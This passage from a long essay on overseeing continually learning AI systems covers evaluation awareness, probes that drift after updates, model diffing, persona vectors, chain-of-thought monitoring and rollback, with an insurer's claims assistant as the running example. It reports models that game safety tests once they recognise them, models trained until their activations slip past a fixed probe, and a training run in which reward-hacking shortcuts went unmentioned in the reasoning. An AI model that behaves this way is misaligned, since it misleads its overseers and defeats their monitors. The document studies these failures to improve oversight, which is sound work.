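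One possible design uses contractive updates, which bring any two states closer together when both receive the same inputs. If every session reduces the gap by 10%, it falls to a tenth of its original size in 22 sessions. Errors in measuring the starting state therefore fade, and copies that receive the same inputs converge. But the effects of experience fade at the same rate. The assistant would largely forget what a handler taught it 22 sessions ago unless someone kept repeating the lesson, and companies want continual learning mainly because it lasts. A practical design might apply contraction only to traits that ought to stay constant, such as honesty, if developers could separate those from everything else the system learns.

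Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable. If forecasts are reliable for 46 sessions, the insurer could let the assistant learn for 40, suspend learning, measure its profile again, and start a new forecast from there. Circuit breakers pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system or detects movement towards an unfamiliar region, so they are only as reliable as the monitor. Exploration driven by curiosity takes a system to states that evaluators would otherwise never see, but makes it more sensitive to small differences. A preference for avoiding surprises makes the system steadier but may trap it in a bad habit.

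Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that general-purpose learning systems may be unable to avoid chaos and multiple attractors, and say that only the experiments they propose could settle the question. They also address the objection that testing is already hopeless, since users can build new agents around a released model in ways its developer never tried. They agree that this is a problem, but treat it as a further reason to study trajectories, because many such agents learn in context or store memories.

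Others would rely on output filters, or on existing methods for systems that learn one well-defined task after another. Filters can still block plainly harmful text, but they may miss abilities that a system develops later, or detect them too late. Testing after every step works for a system with ten tasks and one copy, but becomes impractical when a system can attempt almost anything and learns separately from each user.

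Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their proposal, which is that developers would be free not to adopt these designs. A system that learns without limits may well sell better than one that stops every 40 sessions for an examination. The researchers expect that fixing this will require governance, and they leave the details to later work.

### Systems that recognise tests

A drift test on real claims examines the assistant's actual work, but a fixed question set or a sandbox is informative only if the system behaves there as it would in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,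 that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

One reason for concern is that models can recognize tests. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

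A model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, so the 96% does not show how far off the test results were. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes audits by Anthropic that came closer to measuring this. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. The score passed the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

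*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat. When a line added to the prompt said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task and a few days' work.

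Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

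The two findings may be compatible. In the added line, peralice also told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which strongly hints at what the evaluators wanted to see. If so, supervisors should worry less about whether a system notices a test than about what purpose it attributes to the test. Hsu and Arnesen report that the gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

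In a system that learns, the ability to recognise tests can also change over time and distort the measurement of drift. Suppose a model doesn't recognise a test in January and cheats in 34% of runs, but by June it has learned to recognise the test and cheats in 7%. Its supervisors would record a large improvement even if its conduct at work hadn't changed. Barez describes how this might happen without any intention to deceive, as a model picks up on the formal wording and systematic questioning typical of evaluations. Apollo Research (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test, which would make the distortion harder to detect.

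Deleting the tested copy keeps the assistant from remembering the test, but the assistant could still recognise the style of later tests. The insurer can make this harder by regularly rewriting its test claims and mixing them into the normal queue. Each claim would then need a believable customer history, and the insurer would have to make sure that none of the test claims were paid.

The insurer can also avoid artificial tests by having experienced staff decide a random sample of real claims again, without seeing the assistant's decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests with monitoring in actual use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. But a sample of real claims contains only the situations that happen to arise. To find out what its assistant would do when a claimant offers it a bribe, the insurer will probably have to stage one.

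## Monitoring from inside: reading and reversing a change

An insurer that tests its claims assistant with a staged bribe learns how the assistant responds to that bribe on that day. Anyone who holds the assistant's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text, usually several thousand per layer for each token. Two versions of the assistant can give the same answer with different activations, so supervisors might notice a change before it affects any decision. A company that rents its model normally cannot see the activations, but it may be able to read the system's stored memories and written reasoning.

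### Measuring how similar two versions are

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) condenses the comparison of two networks into one number. Evaluators run both versions on the same examples and record the activations in one layer. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each example and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, they calculate

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

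where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives a geometric interpretation. For each version, one can work out how similar the activations are for every pair of examples. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting tables of similarities, and it runs from 0 to 1. Two versions of the claims assistant would score high if both represented burst pipes in much the same way as leaking roofs, and both represented stolen cars differently.

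The calculation takes little computation and needs no labelled data, but it can mislead when there are few examples. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that the ordinary version of CKA gives high scores even to pairs of random matrices if there are many dimensions and little data. With m examples and d units in each network, purely random activations score about d / (m + d). If the insurer used 300 test claims and a layer of 4,096 units, two networks with nothing in common could score 0.93. With 100,000 claims, they would score 0.04. A debiased version of CKA corrects the error by leaving out each example's similarity to itself.

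Units with a large range also dominate the score, and more data does not fix this. Suppose one unit tracks the length of a claim, with a standard deviation of 10, and another tracks signs of fraud, with a standard deviation of 1. If an update left the first alone and replaced the second with something unrelated, CKA would be 10,000 / 10,001, or 0.9999.

CKA also ignores rotation. If an update rotates all the activations together, the score stays at exactly 1, but any tool that detects fraud using the old direction may stop working. A low score can also mislead. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks trained on the same tasks and found that the scores grouped them by architecture. CKA may help supervisors find the layers that an update changed most, but they need other tools to tell whether the change matters.

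### Probes after an update

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to train one, and running it takes almost no compute. But the coefficients fit the version of the network on which the probe was trained, so the probe may misread later versions.

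Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy by its AUC. For a probe that detects harmful requests, this is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, then updated the models in twelve ways. Duan ran 2,520 tests of the unchanged probes on the updated models, covering different layers and training samples.

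| What the probe detects | Median AUC before the update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57% of tests | 28% of tests |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

The type of update mattered even more. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, caused a fall of 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning caused a fall that large in between 43% and 54% of tests, and made about one probe in seven unusable. Continual learning in the weights is much more like fine-tuning than quantization.

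A small drop in AUC can also accompany a large drop in detection at the threshold a company would use. A company with thousands of claims a day would set a probe's threshold to keep false alarms rare. The median AUC of the high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the share of high-stakes prompts they caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

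The information had usually survived the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. An easier repair needed no labels. Duan ran the old and new versions on the same prompts, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost accuracy, which is a lenient standard, but the personal-data probes returned almost exactly to their original AUC. The method requires a working copy of the old version, which is another reason for the insurer to keep one.

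Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports a much more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by DeepSeek. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the base model on 800,000 examples, a far larger change than most updates. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by no more than 0.03 on the main test set.

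The geometry helps to explain this. If the two classes of request form equal round clouds whose centres are d′ standard deviations apart, and a rotation by an angle θ is all that has changed, an old probe has

AUC = Φ(cos θ · d′ / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A probe that starts at 0.90 falls only to 0.87 after a rotation of 30°, and to 0.74 after 60°. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, where the angles alone predicted 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that a probe ignores.

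The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which pairs alarming but innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with dangerous ones. Duan used the same collection for the probe in the bottom row of the table, which held up best, so the studies agree where they overlap. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers, including some poor ones. A supervisor who relied on Tsatsos's result to reuse a personal-data probe would take a considerable risk.

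A probe's threshold may become unreliable after an update even where its AUC remains high. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a second set of harmful-sounding but benign prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. After an update, the insurer's probe might still rank claims correctly but send far more innocent ones to an investigator.

Neither study tested a long series of updates. Suppose each of five monthly updates rotated the direction by another 30°, each time into a new dimension. Each update would remove only about 13% of the remaining separation, but after all five the old probe would keep 0.866⁵, or just under half, of the original separation, and its AUC would fall from 0.90 to about 0.73.

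Both studies also concern properties of the input. A request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever version receives it, so the correct answer stays the same when the model changes. Supervisors of a learning system also want to know about the system itself, such as whether it still believes what it did at release. For this purpose, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, confirmed that they worked on held-out data (AUC of about 0.95 on one model and 0.97 on the other), and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions. If such a probe's reading falls after an update, either the model's belief has changed or the direction in which it stores beliefs has rotated. Testing the probe on statements that the update should not have affected would help tell these apart.

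A probe can also fail because a system learns to satisfy it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models with a probe's score as the only alignment signal. When the probe stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but the models remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their activations had moved to the other side of the probe's boundary. Repeatedly refitting the probe during training reduced harmfulness substantially. Probes trained from scratch on the finished models detected harmful responses about as well as probes on the original models did, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90.

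That is good evidence that developers can train against a probe without making the property undetectable, although the researchers did not test stronger optimisation. The result with the fixed probe is more relevant to supervisors of a deployed system. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent which sees and learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to get past it. If the claims assistant recorded which of its decisions triggered an alarm, the insurer would be unintentionally training it against the monitor.

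### Finding changes nobody thought to look for

Supervisors need to know what they are looking for before they can train a probe. Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find what has changed, including changes supervisors did not anticipate. One common tool is the crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of features for both versions. A feature is a recurring pattern of activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

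For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations from both versions, joins them into one list, and reconstructs the list from a small number of features. Each feature has one pattern for the old version and one for the new. If the old pattern is close to zero, the feature is probably new. People then read the texts that activate the feature to work out what it represents.

Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that the original training method made some features look new even though both versions of the model had them. They used a corrected method to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The features specific to the chat version included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

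Crosscoders can even compare models from different developers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It tests relevant features by amplifying them and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Comparing unrelated models matters for an insurer that switches suppliers, because its old probes won't work on the new model. But each comparison in the paper used activations for 100 million tokens, and repeating that every night for a system that learns every day would be expensive.

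Small changes are harder to find. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of features for each token, and it reconstructs the activations best by using them for what the two versions have in common. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that a crosscoder therefore rarely selects features specific to a narrow round of fine-tuning. The paper adds a term to the training objective that rewards reconstructing the difference between the versions. It also reserves some features for what the versions share and prevents those features from encoding the difference. The changes that supervisors worry about may well be this narrow, since a few corrections about late invoices leave most of a model as it was.

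A more direct approach is to subtract one version's activations from the other's and study only the result. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) proposes this for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues averaged the differences over the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they amplified this average and added it back, the model produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. Someone with both sets of weights could get a good idea of what the model had learned without seeing the fine-tuning data.

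But the traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. A system that learns from everyday work gets a similar mixture, so its traces may be fainter than those in most published experiments.

An assistant that learns only by writing notes has the same weights before and after it learns. Supervisors could still compare its activations with and without the notes in the context. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became far less likely to refuse harmful requests after reading its own debugging advice. It would be a good test of whether this comparison can reveal an effect that is hard to spot in the notes.

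### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a character trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding this direction from a short description of the trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. A language model writes instructions that encourage flattery, instructions that discourage it, and questions that give it a chance to appear. To get the vector, the researchers subtract the average activations of the answers without the trait from those of the answers with it.

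They tested this on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, on various datasets and measured how far the average activations had moved along each vector. The movement correlated closely with how strongly the model then showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

The method can also flag data before any training takes place. For each prompt x, one compares the answer in the training data, y, with the answer the model would have given, y′:

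ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

Here a is the average of the activations over an answer, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length one. If ΔP is clearly positive, the data will probably push the model towards the trait. An insurer whose assistant learned from handlers' corrections each night could calculate ΔP before every update and hold back any batch likely to make the assistant too eager to please.

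Someone has to choose the traits, so the check gives no warning about a tendency that nobody thought of. An attacker might also spread the harmful examples over many nights, a problem that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises for training-data filters in general. A company that fine-tunes a model once can screen the whole dataset together, but a system that learns in use may receive the examples one at a time.

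The vectors can also go out of date. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and found that fine-tuning rotated them about as much as it rotated the safety direction. Persona vectors are probably affected too. Evaluators can extract them again from the new version without human labels. But if the model's representation of flattery has also changed, the new vector will measure something slightly different from the old one.

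### Reading memories, reasoning and prompts

Supervisors can read memories stored as text without a classifier. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes stored memories as an excellent complement to monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions, because they give an overview of what it has learned as well as what it is thinking at the moment. Memories that aren't text may still be partly readable. In one design, for example, the stored activations correspond to a particular document.

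Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI tested how much this helps. A second model read the reasoning of o3-mini, a reasoning model, during programming tasks and looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. This could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. The monitor could also be weaker than the model it monitored, which is encouraging for people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

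Reading the reasoning on each task still gives only a piecemeal view of what a system has learned. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) points out that a strategy for rare situations stays hidden until one arises, and that people who find a bad strategy in the reasoning have no direct way to remove it. Biddulph and Carroll instead had systems learn by rewriting their own instructions. They used *GEPA*, in which a language model reviews attempts at a task, describes what went right or wrong, and proposes a better prompt. The weights stay fixed, so everything the system learns is in the prompt.

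Biddulph and Carroll applied this to tasks with exploitable scoring. The resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language, and the researchers could remove an exploit by deleting its description. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have spread the same exploit over the weights.

*GEPA* claims in its subtitle that its method can outperform reinforcement learning, which often needs thousands of attempts to learn a new task. But Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that in their work it did not match reinforcement learning that changes the weights, and that it may be impractical to put everything a system needs to know in a single prompt. The advantage probably depends on the task, since a rule about invoices fits in a sentence but the skill of recognising a doctored photograph may not.

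Written reasoning may also become less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Opaque memory could have a similar effect, because it would let an agent do any amount of reasoning out of sight.

### Google's training accident

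In October 2026, Google described its safety work on a new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During an earlier training run, developers had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning, which made the reasoning less informative. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

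According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have recorded a large improvement while the model's conduct got worse.

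If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end. The shortcuts it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The penalty thus did little to reduce shortcuts and left many more of them unmentioned.

This was a single small run that did not produce a released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training, so the penalty is the likely cause.

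A deployed system could come under the same pressure without anyone planning it. If claims handlers can read the assistant's reasoning and notes, and tend to give the assistant lower ratings when they object to what they read, it may learn to write more acceptable reasoning and notes while making the same decisions. The insurer can reduce this risk by having one group read the reasoning and notes, and by basing the assistant's feedback only on whether its decisions were right.

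### Whether learning can stay in text

Readable memories are easy to check and delete. They also help developers find faults, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep what a system learns in text. As companies build more tools around text, switching to an opaque method will become harder, so early choices may last.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees that text can be enough for the most ambitious uses. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes his argument about what he calls open-ended continual learning. His example is human history since 30,000 BC, in which people invented new fields, and then further fields that built on those, without outside help. Byrnes believes language models cannot do this at all. If he is wrong, he expects them to need continual changes to their weights, because models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas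 unlike anything in their original training. Centuries of new knowledge held only in a context window would be an extreme case of this.

The argument is persuasive for a system that has to found new sciences, but an insurance assistant doesn't need to do that. The essay describes as plausible a future in which text is enough to automate most office jobs, and companies therefore keep systems with unlimited weight changes mainly for internal use and for trusted partners working on problems such as cancer research. They could release tested snapshots to everyone else. That arrangement would be fragile if opaque learning turned out to be much more capable, since open-source developers might release systems that use it and pressure other developers to follow.

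People can read a note without foreseeing its effect, as with the debugging advice in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Byrnes's argument does not address this further limit of text.

### Restoring an earlier version

The most complete way for supervisors to undo a harmful change is to save the system's state z at regular intervals and restore a version from before the change. If the saved copy, or checkpoint, includes everything that affects the output, restoring it brings back the old probabilities p(· | z, x) exactly. In practice, a company may save the weights but forget the memories, the instructions or the search index, and restoring the weights then creates a combination that nobody has tested.

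Supervisors also have to decide how far back to roll the model. If the insurer has a year of nightly checkpoints and the fault has persisted since it first appeared, it can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the year that can't contain the start of the fault, and repeat. This finds the night the fault began in about nine tests instead of 365.

Storage can be a problem for systems that learn in their weights. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If each of the insurer's 500 employees had a separate version, a full set of checkpoints would need 7 terabytes every night. Developers can avoid most of this storage by leaving the original weights alone and putting what the system learns into an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Detaching the adapter restores the release version exactly. Some companies merge adapters into the main weights.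 Duan found that merging makes almost no difference to how probes perform, but companies that merge can undo the learning only if they have kept the adapter or the original weights.

Restoring an earlier version also removes everything useful that the assistant has learned since. The insurer could replay the later experience without the part that caused the fault, if it has kept the records and knows which part that was. If the restored assistant just resumes the same work, it may develop the same fault again. A rollback does not recover payments the assistant has already made, or change the habits of claimants who have learned what gets a claim approved.

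### Deleting what a system has learned

Deleting a single note is more precise than a rollback, but it removes the lesson only if no trace exists anywhere else. Suppose the assistant writes a note that late invoices from plumbers are suspicious, then checks such invoices more closely and writes 30 notes about irregularities it finds. If a supervisor deletes the original note, the other 30 will probably lead the assistant to keep checking these invoices more closely. The insurer could record which notes were in the context whenever the assistant wrote a new one, so that supervisors can trace and review everything that followed from a mistake. Supervisors also need to see every memory, which users of ChatGPT's summary page cannot do.

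Sharing a store makes both methods harder. If 500 copies of the assistant use one store, restoring a single copy achieves nothing, because it will load the same bad note at the start of its next session. Restoring the whole store removes the note for everyone, but also discards what the other 499 employees have taught the assistant. Some copies may also have repeated the lesson in private notes or in messages to other systems. To remove it completely, a supervisor has to find all of these, and they may be worded differently.

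Information stored in a model's weights cannot be deleted as a separate entry. Irregular showed that a model could reproduce sensitive information after losing access to the source, so deleting the original file does not remove the information from the model. The reliable remedy is to return to weights from before the model learned the information and train again without it. Training the current model not to reveal the information is cheaper, but the suppressed information may resurface in another context.

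### Blocking updates and switching learning off

Because undoing a change is difficult, it may be better to stop it from taking effect. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a system could hold back each update until a monitor has approved the output it came from. If the monitor rejects the output, the system tries again and learns nothing from the rejected attempt. According to the essay, this is unlikely to make systems much less capable. Most of the benefit comes from checking the latest output. Redoing earlier actions as well would require many saved copies, which could be impractical for an agent with a large memory.

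The protection depends on what the monitor detects. For example, a monitor that judged outputs by customer satisfaction would have approved the refund that preceded the collapse in Shao and colleagues' customer-service experiment.

Switching learning off is the simplest measure, and it works even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. But the system keeps what it has learned, and it can still learn within a session until someone ends it. Halting the whole system, as with the "stop" button in the EU AI Act, prevents further harm, but the system will have the same memories and weights when it restarts.

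A system with learning switched off also stops adapting to new laws, new products and new kinds of fraud, so the insurer would have to plan for people to take over the cases the system no longer handles well. A learning system may stop deferring to people, so its checkpoints and the control that switches learning off should be kept where it has no permission to change them. The coding agent in Irregular's experiment had permission to replace its own weights.

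## Studies of people who oversee a changing system

The person who has to respond to a drift alarm or decide whether to restore a checkpoint is often a user like the claims handler, who sees the assistant's decisions one at a time and can't inspect its weights. Experienced handlers choose which decisions to check using a mental model of the assistant, which is their idea of what it does well and where it goes wrong. This mental model can go out of date when the assistant changes.

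### A more accurate assistant and a worse team

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game in which players and an AI called Marvin sorted objects as defective or sound. Players saw features such as an object's shape, colour and size, and Marvin recommended a label. They could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted every recommendation would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

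To earn money, players had to learn when Marvin failed. Its errors followed a pattern. For example, it might fail on every blue square. The researchers made the correct labels random, so players could not get better at the task, only at predicting when Marvin would fail.

Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers switched to a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For another, the new version failed on only some of the objects that the old one had mislabelled, for instance small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and this group's results improved. For the third group, the new version failed on objects that the old one had labelled correctly. These players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors by losing money.

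The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose a user knows exactly where the old version of a system fails. The old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, but the new one fails on 10 that the old one got right.

| Version and user | Recommendations accepted | Of these, wrong | Earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, user keeps old habits | 80 | 10 | $1.20 |
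| New version, user has learned its errors | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

The 10 new errors occur in the kinds of cases the user had stopped checking. The new version also correctly handles 15 of the 20 cases the old one got wrong, but the user doesn't benefit while still working those cases out by hand. If the user needs 100 cases to adjust, they lose $2.00 in that time and afterwards gain only $0.20 per 100 cases. Breaking even therefore takes another 1,000 cases, and an assistant that learns every day may change again before then.

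Real work can be harder than the game. Players learned the result of each decision immediately, but a claims handler who accepts a fraudulent claim may not discover the fraud for months, if at all.

### Measuring and improving compatibility

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility score as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

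In the example, C is 70/80, or 0.875. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the score would average 0.85, so this update is barely more compatible than chance. A score of 1 means no new errors. Users can also be safe with a lower score if all the new errors fall on cases they check anyway. The researchers call such an update locally compatible, because it fits one user's mental model.

They also tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or patients would die in hospital. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the larger training set raised the AUC of a model predicting hospital deaths from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model misclassified 60% of the cases the old one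 had classified correctly.

Their remedy is a penalty during retraining. If L is the usual measure of error that training tries to reduce, they replace it with

L + λ · D

where D equals L on the cases the old version got right and zero on all others. With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible at little cost in performance, but pushing compatibility higher made the new model noticeably worse. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to each user's experience, since a new error matters most to people who often meet that kind of case.

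A system that learns every night would need this penalty every night, and small losses would add up. If each update broke one in a thousand of the answers that had been right since release, only 69% of the original correct answers (0.999³⁶⁵) would have stayed right throughout the first year, even though every update scored 0.999. Supervisors would therefore also have to compare the system with the version their staff last got used to.

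The problem extends to language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) measures negative flips, cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. The rate exceeded 60% in the worst update it examined. Updates that improved performance only slightly caused more flips, a worrying result for continual learning, which consists of many small updates. Training an adapter for compatibility reduced the flips and kept most of the improvement. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies a similar count to the search component of systems that retrieve documents, which can show when a new search method misses evidence that the old one found.

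These later studies compare models' outputs, so the evidence that compatibility helps people still comes mainly from the Marvin game, where the researchers set the error patterns by hand and did not use the retraining penalty.

### Whether people notice a change

If users knew that an incompatible update had happened, they could protect themselves by checking more carefully afterwards. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits with the help of facial recognition. Each participant did eight searches, and the software randomly used an old or a new model for each one without indicating which. From the second search on, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search.

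Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it hadn't. Yet the old model returned 378 candidates on average and the new one 20, and participants could see these numbers as they made the comparison.

Participants noticed some difference in quality, rating the new model's accuracy at 34 and the old one's at 18 on a scale from −100 to 100 without knowing which they had used. But most searches involved a different portrait, so poor results could come from either a worse model or a more difficult portrait. A claims handler has the same difficulty telling whether the assistant has become stricter or the recent claims are worse.

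Participants recognised 63% of the true matches in the better model's results, compared with 56% for the old model, and wrongly accepted about as many false matches as they had with the old one. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement. That may understate the benefit, because the measure counts only matches that the software had already found, and the new model found more of them.

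The researchers then recruited ten regular users of a photo-identification website and told them that a new model was available, but not how it differed. For two weeks, the users could switch between the models. They preferred the new one for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, with no single preference for the other 19. Their explanations contradicted one another. One user suspected that the new model read inscriptions on the pictures, while others thought the old one gave more weight to headgear. Some found the old model slower, although both took the same time.

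People may start experimenting again when a new version has its own name. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggests that a new model can restart the exploration people go through when they first use a chatbot. Users don't get this prompt to explore when an assistant keeps learning under the same name without announcing it.

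People can also continue to distrust a system after it has been repaired. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found in experiments that as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered people's trust over many later interactions. When the errors affected only one type of question, people lost trust mainly in answers of that type. If the insurer restored a good version of its assistant after a bad week, its handlers might keep rejecting sound advice about late invoices for some time.

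### Judging the effects of one's own corrections

People who correct a system can also misjudge it because they tend to assume that their corrections helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 people and a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves, and the software then proposed an updated agent. Participants who saw the old and new versions side by side could accept or reject the update, and the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse.

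The result depended on which grid the demonstration used. Some participants saw both versions of the agent on the grid where they had just given their corrections. When an update made the agent worse across a range of grids, these participants chose correctly only 42% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. Other participants saw the grid where the two versions' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

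Participants who had watched the familiar grid felt more strongly that they could see what their feedback had changed. They were also slightly better at judging whether the agent had improved on that grid. Similarly, a handler who corrects the claims assistant and then sees it get the same claim right has good evidence about that claim but very little about the others.

An insurer could copy only part of the better demonstration. Solomon and colleagues had a formula that scored every outcome, so they could pick the most revealing grid. The insurer could find claims on which two versions disagree, but would still need someone to decide which version was right.

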